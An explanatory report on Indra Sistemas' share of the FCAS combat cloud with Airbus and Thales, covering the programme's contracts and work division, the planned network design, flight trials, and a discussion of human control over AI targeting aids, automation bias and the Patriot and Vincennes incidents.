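# Indra Sistemas and the FCAS combat cloud with Airbus and Thales

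## Indra's place in the programme

The combat cloud is the data network that France, Germany and Spain planned for the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), their joint programme for air warfare from about 2040. It was to link crewed fighters, drones, satellites, ships and ground forces, share data between them in real time, and give crews decision-support software. Airbus led the work from Germany, with Thales, a French defence electronics group, and Indra Sistemas, a Spanish technology and defence company, as main partners. France and Germany gave up the joint fighter at the centre of FCAS in June 2026 and said they would continue the cloud, but the existing contracts run out that year, according to *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech* (Sprenger, 2026).

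### The programme and its parts

President Emmanuel Macron of France and Chancellor Angela Merkel of Germany launched FCAS in 2017, and Spain joined two years later. News reports tend to use the name for two different things. *The Restructuring of FCAS* (Archambault, 2026), a policy brief for the German Council on Foreign Relations, distinguishes the national FCAS programmes, in which each country plans the future shape of its own air force, from the Next Generation Weapon System (NGWS), the equipment that the three countries set out to develop together. Each country would fit the common equipment into its own forces and add whatever it alone needed. France, for example, treated the nuclear role of its future fighter as a national addition. In ordinary use, FCAS means the entire undertaking, including NGWS.

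The New Generation Fighter, a crewed aircraft to succeed the French Rafale and the German and Spanish Eurofighter, was at the centre of NGWS. It was to fly with remote carriers, which are uncrewed aircraft that can sense, jam, act as decoys or strike. The trade press often calls them "loyal wingmen". The combat cloud was to connect the fighter and the remote carriers to each other and to everything else in the battle.

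The partners divided the development of NGWS into technical work areas called pillars. One company leads each pillar as prime contractor, and a main partner holds one country's share of a pillar led by another company. Archambault lists seven pillars, Indra spoke of eight in 2020, and the companies' 2022 contract announcement has nine entries. These counts differ mostly in how they treat the coordination work that runs across all the technical areas.

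A common plan, known inside the programme as Item Zero, was meant to set the objectives of the whole system and ensure that the pillars' products fit together. All pillars also had to move from one phase to the next together to keep the hardware compatible. This tied the cloud's timetable to the fighter's, regardless of the cloud engineers' own progress.

### How Spain and Indra came in

Spain signed a letter of intent in early 2019 and formally joined the programme at the Paris Air Show that June. Jennings reported in *Spain names Indra as national prime-contractor for FCAS* that the Spanish government had named Indra its national industrial lead on 6 September, to work alongside Dassault Aviation for France and Airbus for Germany. The government passed over Airbus's Spanish arm, which has described itself as the country's acknowledged prime contractor in aerospace and defence.

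One explanation for Spain's choice of Indra as its coordinator is that Airbus already represented Germany. Meta-Defense's *Spain prefers Indra to Airbus DS for its participation in the FCAS* (2019) argued that representing a second country would have strengthened Airbus against Dassault, while Indra's appointment forced Airbus to deal with another large company in its own field. It added that Spain, unlike Germany, lacked the resources to aim to build a combat aircraft one day, so it had less reason to put an aircraft maker in charge. The later division of work only partly supports this trade publication's interpretation of Madrid's motives, because Airbus still received Spain's share of the fighter. Together with the German share, that gave Airbus two thirds of the fighter pillar, which became one of Dassault's standing complaints.

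Work on the combat cloud began without Indra. On 12 February 2020 France and Germany awarded the first demonstrator contract, Phase 1A, for 18 months. Dassault Aviation's *Demonstrator phase launched* (2020) named Airbus as prime contractor for the cloud and Thales as its only main partner, and left "the onboarding of Spain" for later. Eight days after the award, Thales (2020) announced an agreement with Airbus to design the cloud's structure together and carry out a first round of technology demonstrations. The two companies would work within Franco-German cooperation at first, and hoped to extend the work to other European air forces if the member nations agreed.

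Spain's secretary of state for defence, Ángel Olivares, joined the French and German ministers on 20 February 2020 to sign the demonstrator contract, according to EDR Magazine's *FCAS* (2020), but Spanish industry still had no part in the work. In July 2020, Indra signed an amendment that made it a contractor in the Joint Concept Study, which France and Germany had started in February 2019 to define what NGWS should do and how its parts should fit together. Jennings (2020), in *Indra formally joins FCAS alongside Airbus, Dassault*, noted that the amendment also opened the way for other Spanish companies. By then Indra had also signed industrial agreements to enter the cloud pillar as a main partner beside Thales and to lead a new pillar for sensors.

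Spanish industry signed the Phase 1A contract on 9 December 2020, about eight months before the phase was originally due to end. Airbus (2020) described the signing as the end of a ten-month process of bringing Spain in as an equal nation. Indra therefore joined after Airbus and Thales had agreed to draw up the cloud's basic design between them, but early enough to take part in everything after the concept stage.

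In May 2021 Indra announced that the three countries had finished negotiating the content of the next phase and that industry would sign the contract in the coming months, but industry did not sign until December 2022. Archambault traces part of the friction to Spain's entry, because the programme then had to be divided into thirds instead of halves and companies had to reopen settled working agreements. The French and German governments eventually had to force a compromise on working practices.

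### The contracts of December 2022

The French procurement agency, the Direction générale de l'armement (DGA), awarded the Phase 1B contract on behalf of all three governments. Airbus (2022) gave its value as €3.2 billion and its length as about three and a half years. In Phase 1B, the companies were to choose an architecture, mature the technologies and prepare the demonstrators. In Phase 2, they were to build and fly the demonstrators, with the first flights in 2028 or 2029.

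Only the €3.2 billion was under contract, and other figures differ because they cover different periods. *Boosting the FCAS* (2023), in the Spanish defence ministry's magazine *Revista Española de Defensa*, put Phase 1B at some €8 billion through 2028, with a first part of about 36 months worth more than €3 billion. The larger sum evidently includes the demonstrator stage that the companies call Phase 2. The defence minister, Margarita Robles, announced Spain's commitment of €2.5 billion at the contract's public presentation in April 2023. That is close to a third of €8 billion, so it belongs with the longer period.

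The companies divided the Phase 1B work as follows.

| Work area | Lead | Main partners |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of NGWS, demonstrations and consolidation | Airbus, Dassault Aviation and Indra jointly | None |
| New Generation Fighter | Dassault Aviation (France) | Airbus (Germany and Spain) |
| Engine | Eumet, a joint venture of Safran (France) and MTU Aero Engines (Germany) | ITP Aero (Spain) |
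| Remote carriers | Airbus (Germany) | MBDA (France), Satnus (Spain) |
| Combat cloud | Airbus (Germany) | Thales (France), Indra (Spain) |
| Simulation | Airbus, Dassault Aviation and Indra jointly | None |
| Sensors | Indra (Spain) | Thales (France), FCMS (Germany) |
| Stealth | Airbus (Spain) | Dassault Aviation (France), Airbus (Germany) |
| Common working environment | Airbus, Dassault Aviation, Indra and Eumet jointly | None |

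Satnus is a consortium of the Spanish companies GMV, Sener and Tecnobit. FCMS is a German consortium whose members in 2021 were Hensoldt, Rohde & Schwarz, Diehl and ESG. The two pillars that Spain led, sensors and stealth, were not among the four technical areas in the Franco-German announcement of February 2020. To have equal standing, Spain needed pillars of its own to lead, and by then French and German companies had taken the fighter, the engine, the remote carriers and the cloud.

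### Coordinator, sensor lead and cloud partner

Indra held three kinds of role in this structure, and its own announcements have made them easy to confuse. In July 2020 the company presented itself as "the Spanish leader of four of the eight pillars", in the wording of Mönch's *Position as National Coordinator to Champion and Direct Spanish Interests*. Two of the four were cross-cutting areas that Indra ran jointly with Airbus and Dassault. The third was sensors, which Indra led for all three countries. The fourth was the combat cloud, where Indra held only the Spanish share and Airbus ran the pillar as a whole. Revista Española de Defensa likewise credits Indra with leading the cloud "at the national level".

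As national coordinator, Indra represented Spanish industry to Dassault and Airbus, brought Spanish companies into the programme and looked after their share of the work. Other companies led parts of Spain's contribution: Airbus's Spanish arm led Spain's part of the fighter and the entire stealth pillar, ITP Aero handled the engine and Satnus the remote carriers. Indra's role as coordinator also included engineering work, because the three coordinators were jointly responsible for the architecture that was to integrate NGWS, and so for Item Zero. Archambault reports that disagreement over Item Zero helped to block the move to Phase 2. Indra therefore took part in the discussions on which the cloud's future depended, but it had no part in the fighter pillar, where the main dispute was.

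Indra had international authority in the sensors pillar, where it was prime contractor over two main partners, Thales and FCMS. Indra and Thales had equal standing in the combat cloud.

Indra worked under Airbus in the cloud pillar. Indra (2022) described its position as "national responsibility for the Combat Cloud pillar", which is accurate if one reads "national" strictly. Main partners' freedom varied by pillar. In the engine pillar, ITP Aero received some parts of the engine to develop but had no ownership of the joint venture and no role in governing it. In the cloud pillar, by contrast, each main contractor controlled its own work package, according to Archambault, who drew on interviews with people in government, the armed forces, research and industry. That arrangement reduced conflict, and he counts the cloud among the pillars where cooperation seems to have succeeded. Several of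 his interviewees thought it could also hold back the technology, an understandable concern for a network, whose value depends on how well its parts work together.

### What Indra was to do and to gain

Each country paid a third of the cost of NGWS, and its industry was to receive a third of the work. The partners also committed to equal shares within each pillar. The cloud pillar had one company from each country, so Airbus, Thales and Indra would each receive about a third under that principle. None of the contract announcements includes a figure for the cloud that would confirm this.

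The contributions of Airbus and Thales are clearer than Indra's. In their 2020 agreement, Airbus offered its experience with combat and mission aircraft, space systems, and command, communication and intelligence networks, and Thales offered defence equipment, aerospace systems and digital security. These descriptions of expertise do not show which company was to write which software or build which link. In 2022 Ignacio Mataix, then Indra's chief executive, listed a comparable range, from radar and electronic warfare to command and control and cyber defence, but he presented these as the company's strengths across the programme, not as its tasks in the cloud.

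Indra expected Phase 1B to bring it more than €600 million over three years, a little under a fifth of the €3.2 billion contract and more than half of a one-third Spanish share. That is roughly €200 million a year for a company with revenue of about €3 billion in 2020, which is substantial but not enough for the whole business to depend on. When it signed the contract, Indra also forecast more than 1,000 highly skilled jobs in Spain, over 400 of them at Indra itself. The defence ministry's magazine repeated both forecasts.

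The €600 million covers all of Indra's work in Phase 1B, and neither Indra nor the ministry's magazine divided it among the cloud, sensors and the joint tasks. They also did not list Indra's cloud work packages, the products due from each, or the delivery dates. Some of these omissions are normal for a military network, since a list of components and interfaces would help an adversary. But without these details, an outsider cannot tell whether Indra was responsible for a critical part of the cloud or several supporting ones.

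During Phase 1B, Indra held a competition for Spanish start-ups, small firms and technology centres, which drew more than 80 proposals from 70 organisations. Atalayar's *Indra's call has received more than 80 proposals* lists three entries that received honourable mentions in the combat cloud category: a joint entry from the Galician technology centre Gradiant and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, one from Byevolution Creative Factory, and one from The REUSE Company.

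At an event in Madrid in June 2025, Indra presented 17 projects by 14 organisations from outside the traditional defence sector, some finished and others under way. The cloud projects again involved Gradiant and the Barcelona centre, along with Fyla, AG Photonics, the Canary Islands astrophysics institute, IDBotic and Quside. The technologies on show included edge computing (processing data close to where sensors collect it), photonics, quantum technology and cybersecurity, but Indra did not specify which projects used them. Some projects may have involved optical data links, which Indra had listed in 2022 among the cloud's means of connection, but this is inferred only from the names of the photonics firms and the astrophysics institute. Borja López, Indra's chief engineer for the cloud pillar, spoke at the event, so the company had a dedicated engineering lead for its share at least six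 months before Phase 1B could have ended.

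## How the combat cloud is meant to work and what has been shown

Airbus compares the combat cloud to a smartphone. Ignacio Rosell, who leads the product at Airbus, divides it into a communications infrastructure, an operating system and applications, with fighters, drones, ships, satellites and soldiers in place of the phones. The design was less settled than this comparison suggests. Phase 1B was to define the cloud's architecture and data-link concepts, according to *Future Combat Air System*, a slide presentation by Fichefeux, Airbus's head of the programme. The published descriptions therefore concern a planned system.

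### The three layers

The communications layer moves data between platforms, as 5G, Wi-Fi or Bluetooth does for a phone. Radio links would connect nearby aircraft, and satellites would cover longer distances. In June 2023, General Jean-Luc Moritz, the French air force's FCAS director, said the main military requirement was for meshed, redundant networks of several kinds, with no single point of failure (Machi, 2023, *FCAS air chiefs rally around ‘collaborative’ air combat concept*). In a mesh, any aircraft can relay messages for the others, so each message has several possible routes. Using several kinds of link means that jamming one frequency band does not block them all. Moritz also asked for discretion, meaning transmissions that are hard for an enemy to detect. That is hard to reconcile with a mesh, because an aircraft has to transmit to relay messages, which can reveal its position.

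The operating system is the common software on each platform. It gives applications a standard way to reach the data and the links, so programmers do not have to rewrite them for every type of aircraft. Rosell wants it to accept both off-the-shelf and custom applications, from Airbus or any other supplier. He also expects the parts to be sold in different ways. Satellite connectivity could be a paid service, and an application in an aircraft's mission system could be a product.

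The combat cloud's applications combine sensor readings, plan routes, direct remote carriers and rank threats. Airbus' *A system of systems with the NGWS at its core* describes the connected platforms as sensors, weapon carriers and command posts. A pilot could therefore take over command tasks now handled by a headquarters or control aircraft, which is why Moritz called the planned fighter a "command fighter".

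### From a detection to a pilot's display

Suppose a remote carrier flies towards a hostile air-defence radar. Its electronic support measures, which are receivers that detect radar signals without transmitting, give the radar's direction and the characteristics of its signal. The carrier's own computer would reduce the raw signal to a short report with the time, the carrier's position, the bearing, the likely error and the probable type of radar. This is edge computing, which the Spanish Ministry of Defence names among the technologies behind the system. It reduces the data sent over the radio link, and the carrier still has a usable result if the link fails. AI can be used even at this early stage, to match the signal or a camera image to known types of equipment.

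The carrier then shares its report. Airbus has tried a publish-and-subscribe scheme in flight, in which a platform makes its data available and each user receives only the kinds of data it has signed up for. For example, a pilot's system can receive the location of a missile battery, while the carrier's engine readings go to the maintenance crew.

The next step is sensor fusion, in which software determines whether reports from several platforms concern the same object, converts them to a common time and map, and gives more weight to the more precise ones. If it matches them wrongly, it can merge two missile batteries into one or show one battery as two. In a mesh, the same report can also arrive by two routes. If the software counts it as two independent sightings, it will give the pilot a position that looks more certain than it is. The correct output is a track, an estimate of what the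 object is, where it is and how it is moving, together with the remaining uncertainty.

A decision aid compares the track with the positions, fuel, weapons and tasks of friendly forces. It might propose sending another carrier for a closer look, jamming the radar, flying around it or striking it, in that order. Airbus expects AI to analyse the situation and recommend what to do and in what order. In its description, a person normally has to validate the recommendation before the action proceeds. When combat moves fast, the action proceeds unless the person vetoes it, and AI automates the steps that follow. Whether either arrangement amounts to human control is disputed.

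### What delay and distance do to a track

NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC) published an essay in 2021 arguing that seconds or even milliseconds can decide whether a force survives. Simple arithmetic shows why, using illustrative numbers rather than programme data.

If a target is flying at 300 metres a second and its reported position takes two seconds to reach a pilot's display, the symbol is 600 metres behind the target. With a ten-second delay, the gap is 3 kilometres.

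The receiving computer can correct for much of this by moving the symbol forward along the target's course, provided the report includes an exact time, a speed and a heading. The correction fails when the target turns. If the target begins a hard turn, at five times the acceleration of gravity, just after the sensor reading, the corrected position is wrong by about 100 metres after two seconds. After ten seconds it is wrong by about 2.3 kilometres, and the target is flying roughly at right angles to the displayed course. Good software can therefore manage short delays, but a long delay can make a track useless for aiming a weapon.

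The sideways miss caused by a bearing error grows with distance. At 100 kilometres, an error of one degree puts the line of sight about 1.7 kilometres to one side of the radar. A passive receiver also does not measure distance, so one carrier alone can only place the radar somewhere in a long, narrow wedge.

A second carrier at another angle reduces the uncertainty. If it is also 100 kilometres away, has the same maximum error of one degree and its line of sight crosses the first carrier's at a right angle, the two wedges overlap in a patch whose farthest corner is about 2.5 kilometres from the centre. If the carriers fly close together and their lines cross at only ten degrees, the farthest corner is about 20 kilometres away. A radar positioned to the side can also reduce the original 1.7-kilometre error, because radar usually measures distance much more precisely than direction. The benefit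 of a network therefore depends on the positions of its sensors as well as their number.

### When links fail

Jamming can slow the network before cutting it off. Messages take longer routes, capacity shrinks, and the software has to choose which data to send first. For example, it should send a target's position before a video stream. Airbus and Indra describe designs that can keep working in such conditions. Indra markets a combat cloud called Nimbus under its own name. Indra (2026) claims that if the enemy destroys one platform using Nimbus, the others can resume their mission because the information survives elsewhere in the network.

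An aircraft that loses all its links would still have its own sensors and the last shared picture. That picture would become outdated, as in the example, so the display would need to show how old each track is and how far the target could have moved. Two groups that lose contact with each other may also build different pictures, which the software must reconcile when the link returns. In these descriptions, Airbus, Indra and Moritz do not specify what a remote carrier may do on its own while no person can reach it.

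### Indra's technical work

Indra's visible contributions cover all three layers but are mostly research. Indra presented 17 projects in June 2025, and one of those on the cloud came from Quside. Quside usually makes hardware that uses quantum effects to generate random numbers, which are useful for encryption keys, so its project may belong to the communications layer. The other projects concerned sensors, and their participants included Sensia, Anteral, Beamagine and universities in Madrid and Navarre. Gradiant worked on both the cloud and sensors.

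In July 2024, Indra and Celestia TTI, a Spanish antenna company, agreed to develop antennas that cover several civil and military frequency bands and connect with satellites in low, medium, high and geostationary orbits. According to Atalayar's *Indra incorporates Celestia TTI into FCAS programme*, the companies would also develop links between the systems on board an aircraft to support distributed processing. An aircraft that can switch between satellites in different orbits has more ways to stay connected if a signal is jammed or a satellite is lost. The agreement covered concepts and technologies that could later be used in the cloud, not an antenna ready for installation.

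Indra's leadership of the sensors pillar also affects the cloud, because the quality of the sensor readings limits the quality of the fused data. TEDAE, the Spanish aerospace and defence industry association, says Phase 1B is meant to settle the architecture of a network of radio-frequency and optical sensors for the fighter and the remote carriers. Indra, Thales and the German consortium FCMS were to work closely with the cloud's developers, and full development was to start in 2028.

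Nimbus is harder to relate to the joint programme. Indra's *NIMBUS* lists the system's functions as including shorter times from detection to firing, in-flight changes to the mission plan and better use of communication channels, but gives no figures. Indra's data sheet mentions three "core levels" without naming them, so they may not match Airbus's three layers. Indra could use its FCAS experience in Nimbus, or its Nimbus experience in FCAS, but it has not said which components the two share.

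### Early flight trials

No public trial of the joint combat cloud is known. Airbus and Indra have flown their own precursors to it, and SATNUS, the Spanish remote-carrier consortium, has flown tests within NGWS for a different pillar.

Airbus's longest series of tests began in 2018, more than four years before the Phase 1B contract, with money from the German procurement office. The tests used the Do-DT25, a small jet-powered drone, in place of a remote carrier. An early test linked five of the drones to a Learjet that served as the command aircraft. In 2020 Airbus connected the Learjet to an H145M military helicopter over a mesh network.

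In June 2021, during the German air force's Timber Express exercise, Airbus linked the drones to Eurofighter and Tornado jets by connecting the drones' own data link to Link 16, the standard tactical link that the jets already carried. Janes quotes Airbus as saying that the drones were visible to all the air force's tactical combat aircraft, and could receive and carry out orders, without technical changes to those aircraft. This is useful evidence that new drones can work with old fighters through an existing link, before any combat cloud exists.

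Airbus then tested ways to launch the drones. In December 2021 an A400M transport aircraft released a Do-DT25 over northern Germany. The drone sent data to the A400M throughout the test and came down by parachute, according to Airbus' *Future Combat Air System* (2022). In November 2022 the crew released another, which started its engines and flew under power before a ground station took control and landed it. These trials tested the launch and a single connection, but did little to test whether many users could share a picture of the battlefield.

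### The Finnish demonstration

The most complete public example of the path from detection to action took place over Rovajärvi, Finland, in late summer 2022. Airbus' *European premiere* (2022) describes five Do-DT25 drones flying with an H145M helicopter and a Learjet that played the role of a fighter, all connected by one mesh data link. A simulated second fighter acted as a command aircraft. Two drones used receivers from MBDA Germany to detect a fictional warlord's air-defence positions, and the other three confirmed the positions visually with cameras. The Learjet's crew directed the drones.

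Troops on the ground then asked for air support. Their controller sent a digital request to the helicopter, whose crew commanded one of the camera drones from the cockpit and received its video directly. Finally the controller took partial command of a drone to check the effect of the attack.

Airbus reported that the team completed its mission. Fichefeux says the capabilities demonstrated included fusion of sensor data across the network, AI-based target identification and changes to the mission plan in flight. He also lists "distributed sensor-oriented flying", which presumably means that the drones positioned themselves to give their sensors better views. Neither account includes information on position errors, delays, false identifications or any attempt to jam the link. The trial shows that the steps can work together in a prepared scenario, but not how well they would work against an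 opponent. It was a German-funded Airbus project, with no stated role for Thales or Indra.

### Airbus's own cloud and drone software

A trial in Norway came closer to the layered design. Between 10 and 13 June 2025, Airbus flew a DT25 drone from Andøya with its Combat Cloud Digital Infrastructure, codenamed Goose (European Security & Defence, 2025). Developers had spent three months writing applications with a software kit that reproduces the infrastructure on the ground. During each 60-minute flight, the drone published aircraft and sensor data. Users in the air and on the ground subscribed to the data they needed and retrieved gigabytes of it.

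The main applications monitored the drone's technical condition to predict when it would need maintenance. Airbus argues that other mission applications could run on the same infrastructure through its standard interfaces. That is plausible, but delays that do little harm to maintenance monitoring would be a serious problem for target tracking. Airbus presented Goose as its own investment and as an essential part of the future FCAS, so it is best understood as a forerunner that Airbus hoped to bring into the joint cloud.

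Airbus has also tested software that lets drones divide a task among themselves. In October 2024, two drones from the Czech maker Primoco flew a surveillance mission with Airbus's Mindshare software, exchanging data and detecting threats under human supervision. Airbus (2026) says the tests included an application from Helsing, a German defence AI company, which offers some support for the idea of a system open to other suppliers. At the Berlin air show in June 2026, two Primoco drones completed two surveillance missions in front of the public using MARS Autonomy, a related Airbus product. According to Airbus (2026), an operator can ask the software to find all the missile systems in an area, and it divides the search among the drones. The operator must authorise critical decisions.

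Airbus (2026) reported in May that it had connected the Spanish patrol vessel *Rayo*, an H135 helicopter and two types of drone in an exercise at sea. A pilot in the helicopter controlled the drones from a tablet, and the ship received images from far beyond the range of its own sensors. One of the drones came from another manufacturer, Alpha Unmanned Systems.

In the Timber Express exercise of summer 2026, Airbus fed simulated allies and threats into the systems of real jets, and software from its subsidiary infodas passed data between systems with different security classifications (Airbus, 2026). The trial showed a cheaper way to test a large network, and the security software deals with a problem that any cloud shared by several countries would face. In October 2026, Airbus and the American company Kratos announced the first European flight of the Valkyrie combat drone with Airbus's MARS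 mission system, which they want ready for combat by 2029 (D'Urso, 2026, *Airbus and Kratos Fly Valkyrie Drone in Europe for the First Time*). All of these are Airbus products or partnerships outside the joint cloud.

### Trials by Indra and SATNUS, and Thales's product

On 14 October 2025, Indra demonstrated Nimbus to the head of the Spanish air force at its flight test centre in Rozas, in north-western Spain. Indra (2025) called it a trailblazing flight demonstration in Europe. The test combined real aircraft with simulators and computer-generated forces, and a centre in Madrid received the data immediately for analysis. Indra did not name the aircraft that flew or publish measurements. At the same event, it described a networked "supersensor", still in development, that would combine many sensors into one.

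Indra (2026) announced another Nimbus demonstration for an exercise in Albacete on 18 and 19 March 2026. The announcement was published before the exercise, so it contains no results. Indra also claimed to lead the development of Nimbus-type technology in Europe, a claim that can only refer to its own product because Airbus led the joint cloud.

Thales sells a secure computing product, *NEXIUM Defence Cloud*, that can host classified data on land, in the air and at sea. Thales lists French and NATO military networks among its uses. That experience is relevant to the common software layer, but it is not evidence that fighters and remote carriers can exchange target data in combat.

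The SATNUS flights have the strongest link to the joint programme. SATNUS's first campaign lasted two weeks and tested a modified target drone, its ground control and its communications, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SATNUS completes successful flight test campaign for NGWS/FCAS programme*. In the third campaign, which SATNUS reported in November 2025, several drones flew together in autonomous formations, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *SATNUS Completes Third FCAS Flight Campaign* (2025).

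The fourth campaign, in March 2026, involved nine flights by up to three real drones and two simulated ones. The drones ran teaming software that SATNUS had developed with Airbus and MBDA. Sener, one of the consortium's members, reports that the drones flew in formation, made evasive manoeuvres, changed their mission plan and navigated together in "denied environments", which usually means places where an enemy blocks satellite navigation or communications. They also used cameras to detect other aircraft and calculate their distance. Officials from all three countries watched the last three flights, and SATNUS said that it had met every objective.

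This test of joint NGWS technology belonged to the remote-carrier pillar. It showed that drones can coordinate with each other, which the cloud would need, but it did not test the shared network that Airbus, Thales and Indra were designing. The partners planned to connect the fighter and remote-carrier demonstrators to that network on flights in 2028 or 2029. Without the joint fighter, they would have to use existing Eurofighters and Rafales or a stand-in such as the Learjet that flew in Finland.

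## Whether people would keep control of force

Airbus says a person in its combat cloud could either approve an action before it proceeds or veto one that would otherwise go ahead. *The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS*, a white paper by Azzano, Boria and other Airbus engineers, uses the standard names for these roles. A human in the loop makes the decisions and acts, while a human on the loop watches the system do so and can intervene. If nobody can intervene, the human is out of the loop. The engineers accept control either in or on the loop as "meaningful human control", the usual term in the international debate on autonomous weapons.

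### The builders' case

In 2019 Airbus and Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute for communication and information processing, set up a working group to propose ethical and legal limits for FCAS. The group aimed for a system under the full control of a responsible human operator at all times, according to DefenseMirror's *Franco German FCAS Sets Up Expert Commission For Responsible Use of Technologies*. Its members include academics, theologians, a foreign ministry official and three Airbus managers. Fraunhofer FKIE calls the group independent, and most of its members come from outside Airbus, but the company helped create it.

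Ansgar Rieks, a retired general and former deputy chief of the German air force, makes the military case for AI in an interview with Ethics and Armed Forces, *If you do without superior technologies, you forgo the ability to act*. He argues that people cannot keep up with the speed and volume of data in modern combat, so they need AI to stay in the loop. He says that if Germany banned it, opponents would use it anyway and win. Rieks would let the machine work largely by itself until it makes a recommendation, but a person could always override it. He also expects a more precise picture of the battlefield to make it easier to follow ethical rules.

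The working group's main practical product is the Ethical AI Demonstrator, a simulation that Airbus commissioned from Fraunhofer FKIE and the company DMI Solutions in 2021. *„Ethics-by-design“ für FCAS* (Koch and Grohs, 2023) describes the demonstrator's scenario, in which a high-flying drone looks for SA-22 batteries, Russian air-defence systems mounted on trucks. Many civilian and friendly trucks look similar, and the enemy may cover the weapons with tarpaulins. The software labels each object, gives a probability and marks the parts of the picture that support the label. The operator can then ask for more information. Wolfgang Koch, Fraunhofer FKIE's chief scientist, presents the demonstrator as a way to work out requirements and familiarise soldiers with AI, which is different from measuring how often they approve a wrong label.

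Thales and Indra, Airbus's partners on the combat cloud, make similar commitments. Thales' *Responsible AI in action* says that the company designs all its products so that operators can take control at any time. Thales is also working on an "autonomy contract", a set of limits on what a drone may do on its own during a mission. Aviation Defence Universe's *Indra Group demonstrates how AI can anticipate threats and improve decision making* reports that Indra claims a human-in-the-loop approach in FaRADAI, a military AI project. But Indra (2026) did not mention human control when it presented IndraMind, an AI platform that it says improves the combat cloud. It promised maximum automation and decisions faster than an opponent can match.

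### When approval becomes nominal

Human Rights Watch (2024) defines autonomous weapons as systems that, once activated, can select a target and use lethal force based on sensor processing alone, without human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses a similar definition. A decision aid that waits for human approval falls outside both definitions. Critics argue that this approval may mean little, and the campaign Stop Killer Robots includes "AI in the targeting cycle" in its call for binding law.

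*Meaningful human control and complex human machine assemblages*, an essay in the journal Ethics and Armed Forces, applies this criticism to the demonstrator. Operators who check most of the labels lose most of the speed that justified the software, but those who skip the checks have to trust the software blindly. The essay also argues that the checks may not explain much. Marking a "radar" and a "cannon" on a picture does not show why the software identified these shapes as a radar and a cannon, or why it identified them as parts of an SA-22. On a busy street, the software would also have to hide less likely targets to keep the display manageable. A low threshold for displaying targets would show the operator more false ones, while a high threshold would hide more real ones.

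How well a person can check the software's proposals depends heavily on how fast they arrive. If the software makes twelve proposals in a minute, a person has five seconds for each. If a proper check takes 20 seconds, one operator can check three of them and must approve, reject or ignore the other nine without checking. Checking all twelve would take four operators. In the demonstrator, one object carries a probability of 83 per cent. If that figure is accurate and all twelve proposals carry it, about two of them are wrong, and an operator checking three at random each minute would catch a wrong one only about once every two minutes.

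These figures do not come from the programme, and many missions would be slower. According to Koch and Grohs, an SA-22 takes about five minutes to become ready to fire, which is enough time for one operator to make fifteen such checks. A network that finds the battery early could therefore give people more time to decide. The risk is that planners use the speed to attack more targets with the same number of people.

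How often people obey a decision aid does not by itself show whether it differs from an autonomous weapon. Suppose ten out of 1,000 proposals are wrong. A careful operator rejects those ten, while an inattentive one rejects ten at random and lets nearly all the errors through. Both accept 99 per cent of the proposals, but only the careful operator controls the use of force. Rieks reports that in German air force tests of AI for operational planning, operators said they would always have made the same choice as the software. He found this troubling because software that only confirms people's choices adds little. The operators' answer also leaves open whether they would have noticed a bad suggestion.

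A trial could measure how often crews miss errors by planting realistic ones among correct proposals. If crews rejected all 60 planted errors, the organisers could be about 95 per cent confident that crews miss fewer than one in 20 errors of that kind. To show with the same confidence that crews miss fewer than one in 100, the trial would need about 300 errors without a miss. It should repeat the test at different speeds and compare approval with veto, because under a veto an operator who is too busy to respond in effect approves the proposal.

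### The Patriot shootings and studies of trust

FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility Minutes of the meeting* (2023), from the working group's March 2023 meeting, cites the American Patriot air-defence system as a reassuring example. According to the minutes, Patriot had used highly automated functions for 30 years without raising significant questions. But in the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

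The British inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft's identification equipment was not working properly, and the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had focused more on recognising generic threats than on false alarms. In 2005 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties near some 60 Patriot units, so even a very rare error was likely to happen.

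The Tornado shootdown is strong evidence that a person's approval can fail to stop a fatal mistake, even with a minute to think. It is weaker evidence against the combat cloud in particular, because the battery was still waiting for its own communications equipment and lacked the wider air picture, which the cloud should provide. The crew also believed that a missile was coming at them, whereas a pilot attacking a truck can often wait. But a network could send one wrong identification to many crews at once.

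The crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) uses the case to illustrate algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good automated advice. The opposite tendency, relying on automated advice too much, is called automation bias.

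Two experiments measured both tendencies. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a 2022 experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including France but not Germany or Spain. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some of the advice was deliberately wrong. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject its advice. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those who knew the most.

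Kahn and colleagues repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves. When the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of following it, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had extensive testing and training. But they were no better than the public at accepting correct advice. In both groups, rejections of correct advice made up about 45 per cent of the cases examined.

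These results count against the idea that people simply obey machines, and suggest that training may help. But the cadets also differed from the public in other ways and took the test three years later, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training. Michael Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was probably not representative of training in the average military.

The test also differs from the cloud in that participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, while the demonstrator's operator sees the software's label straight away. Answering first may make people more willing to reject advice. The public group also got only 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so its members had little reason to trust their own judgement. The cadets got 77 per cent right. No participant was flying an aircraft, under fire or responsible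 for a real death.

More accurate software might make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids of varying accuracy. A crew that has seen 500 correct labels in a row may be badly prepared for a wrong one. A 2025 review found that the most effective designs make users check the advice independently. The cloud could have the pilot classify some objects before it displays the software's answer, but that would take time.

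### What a remote carrier may do without a link

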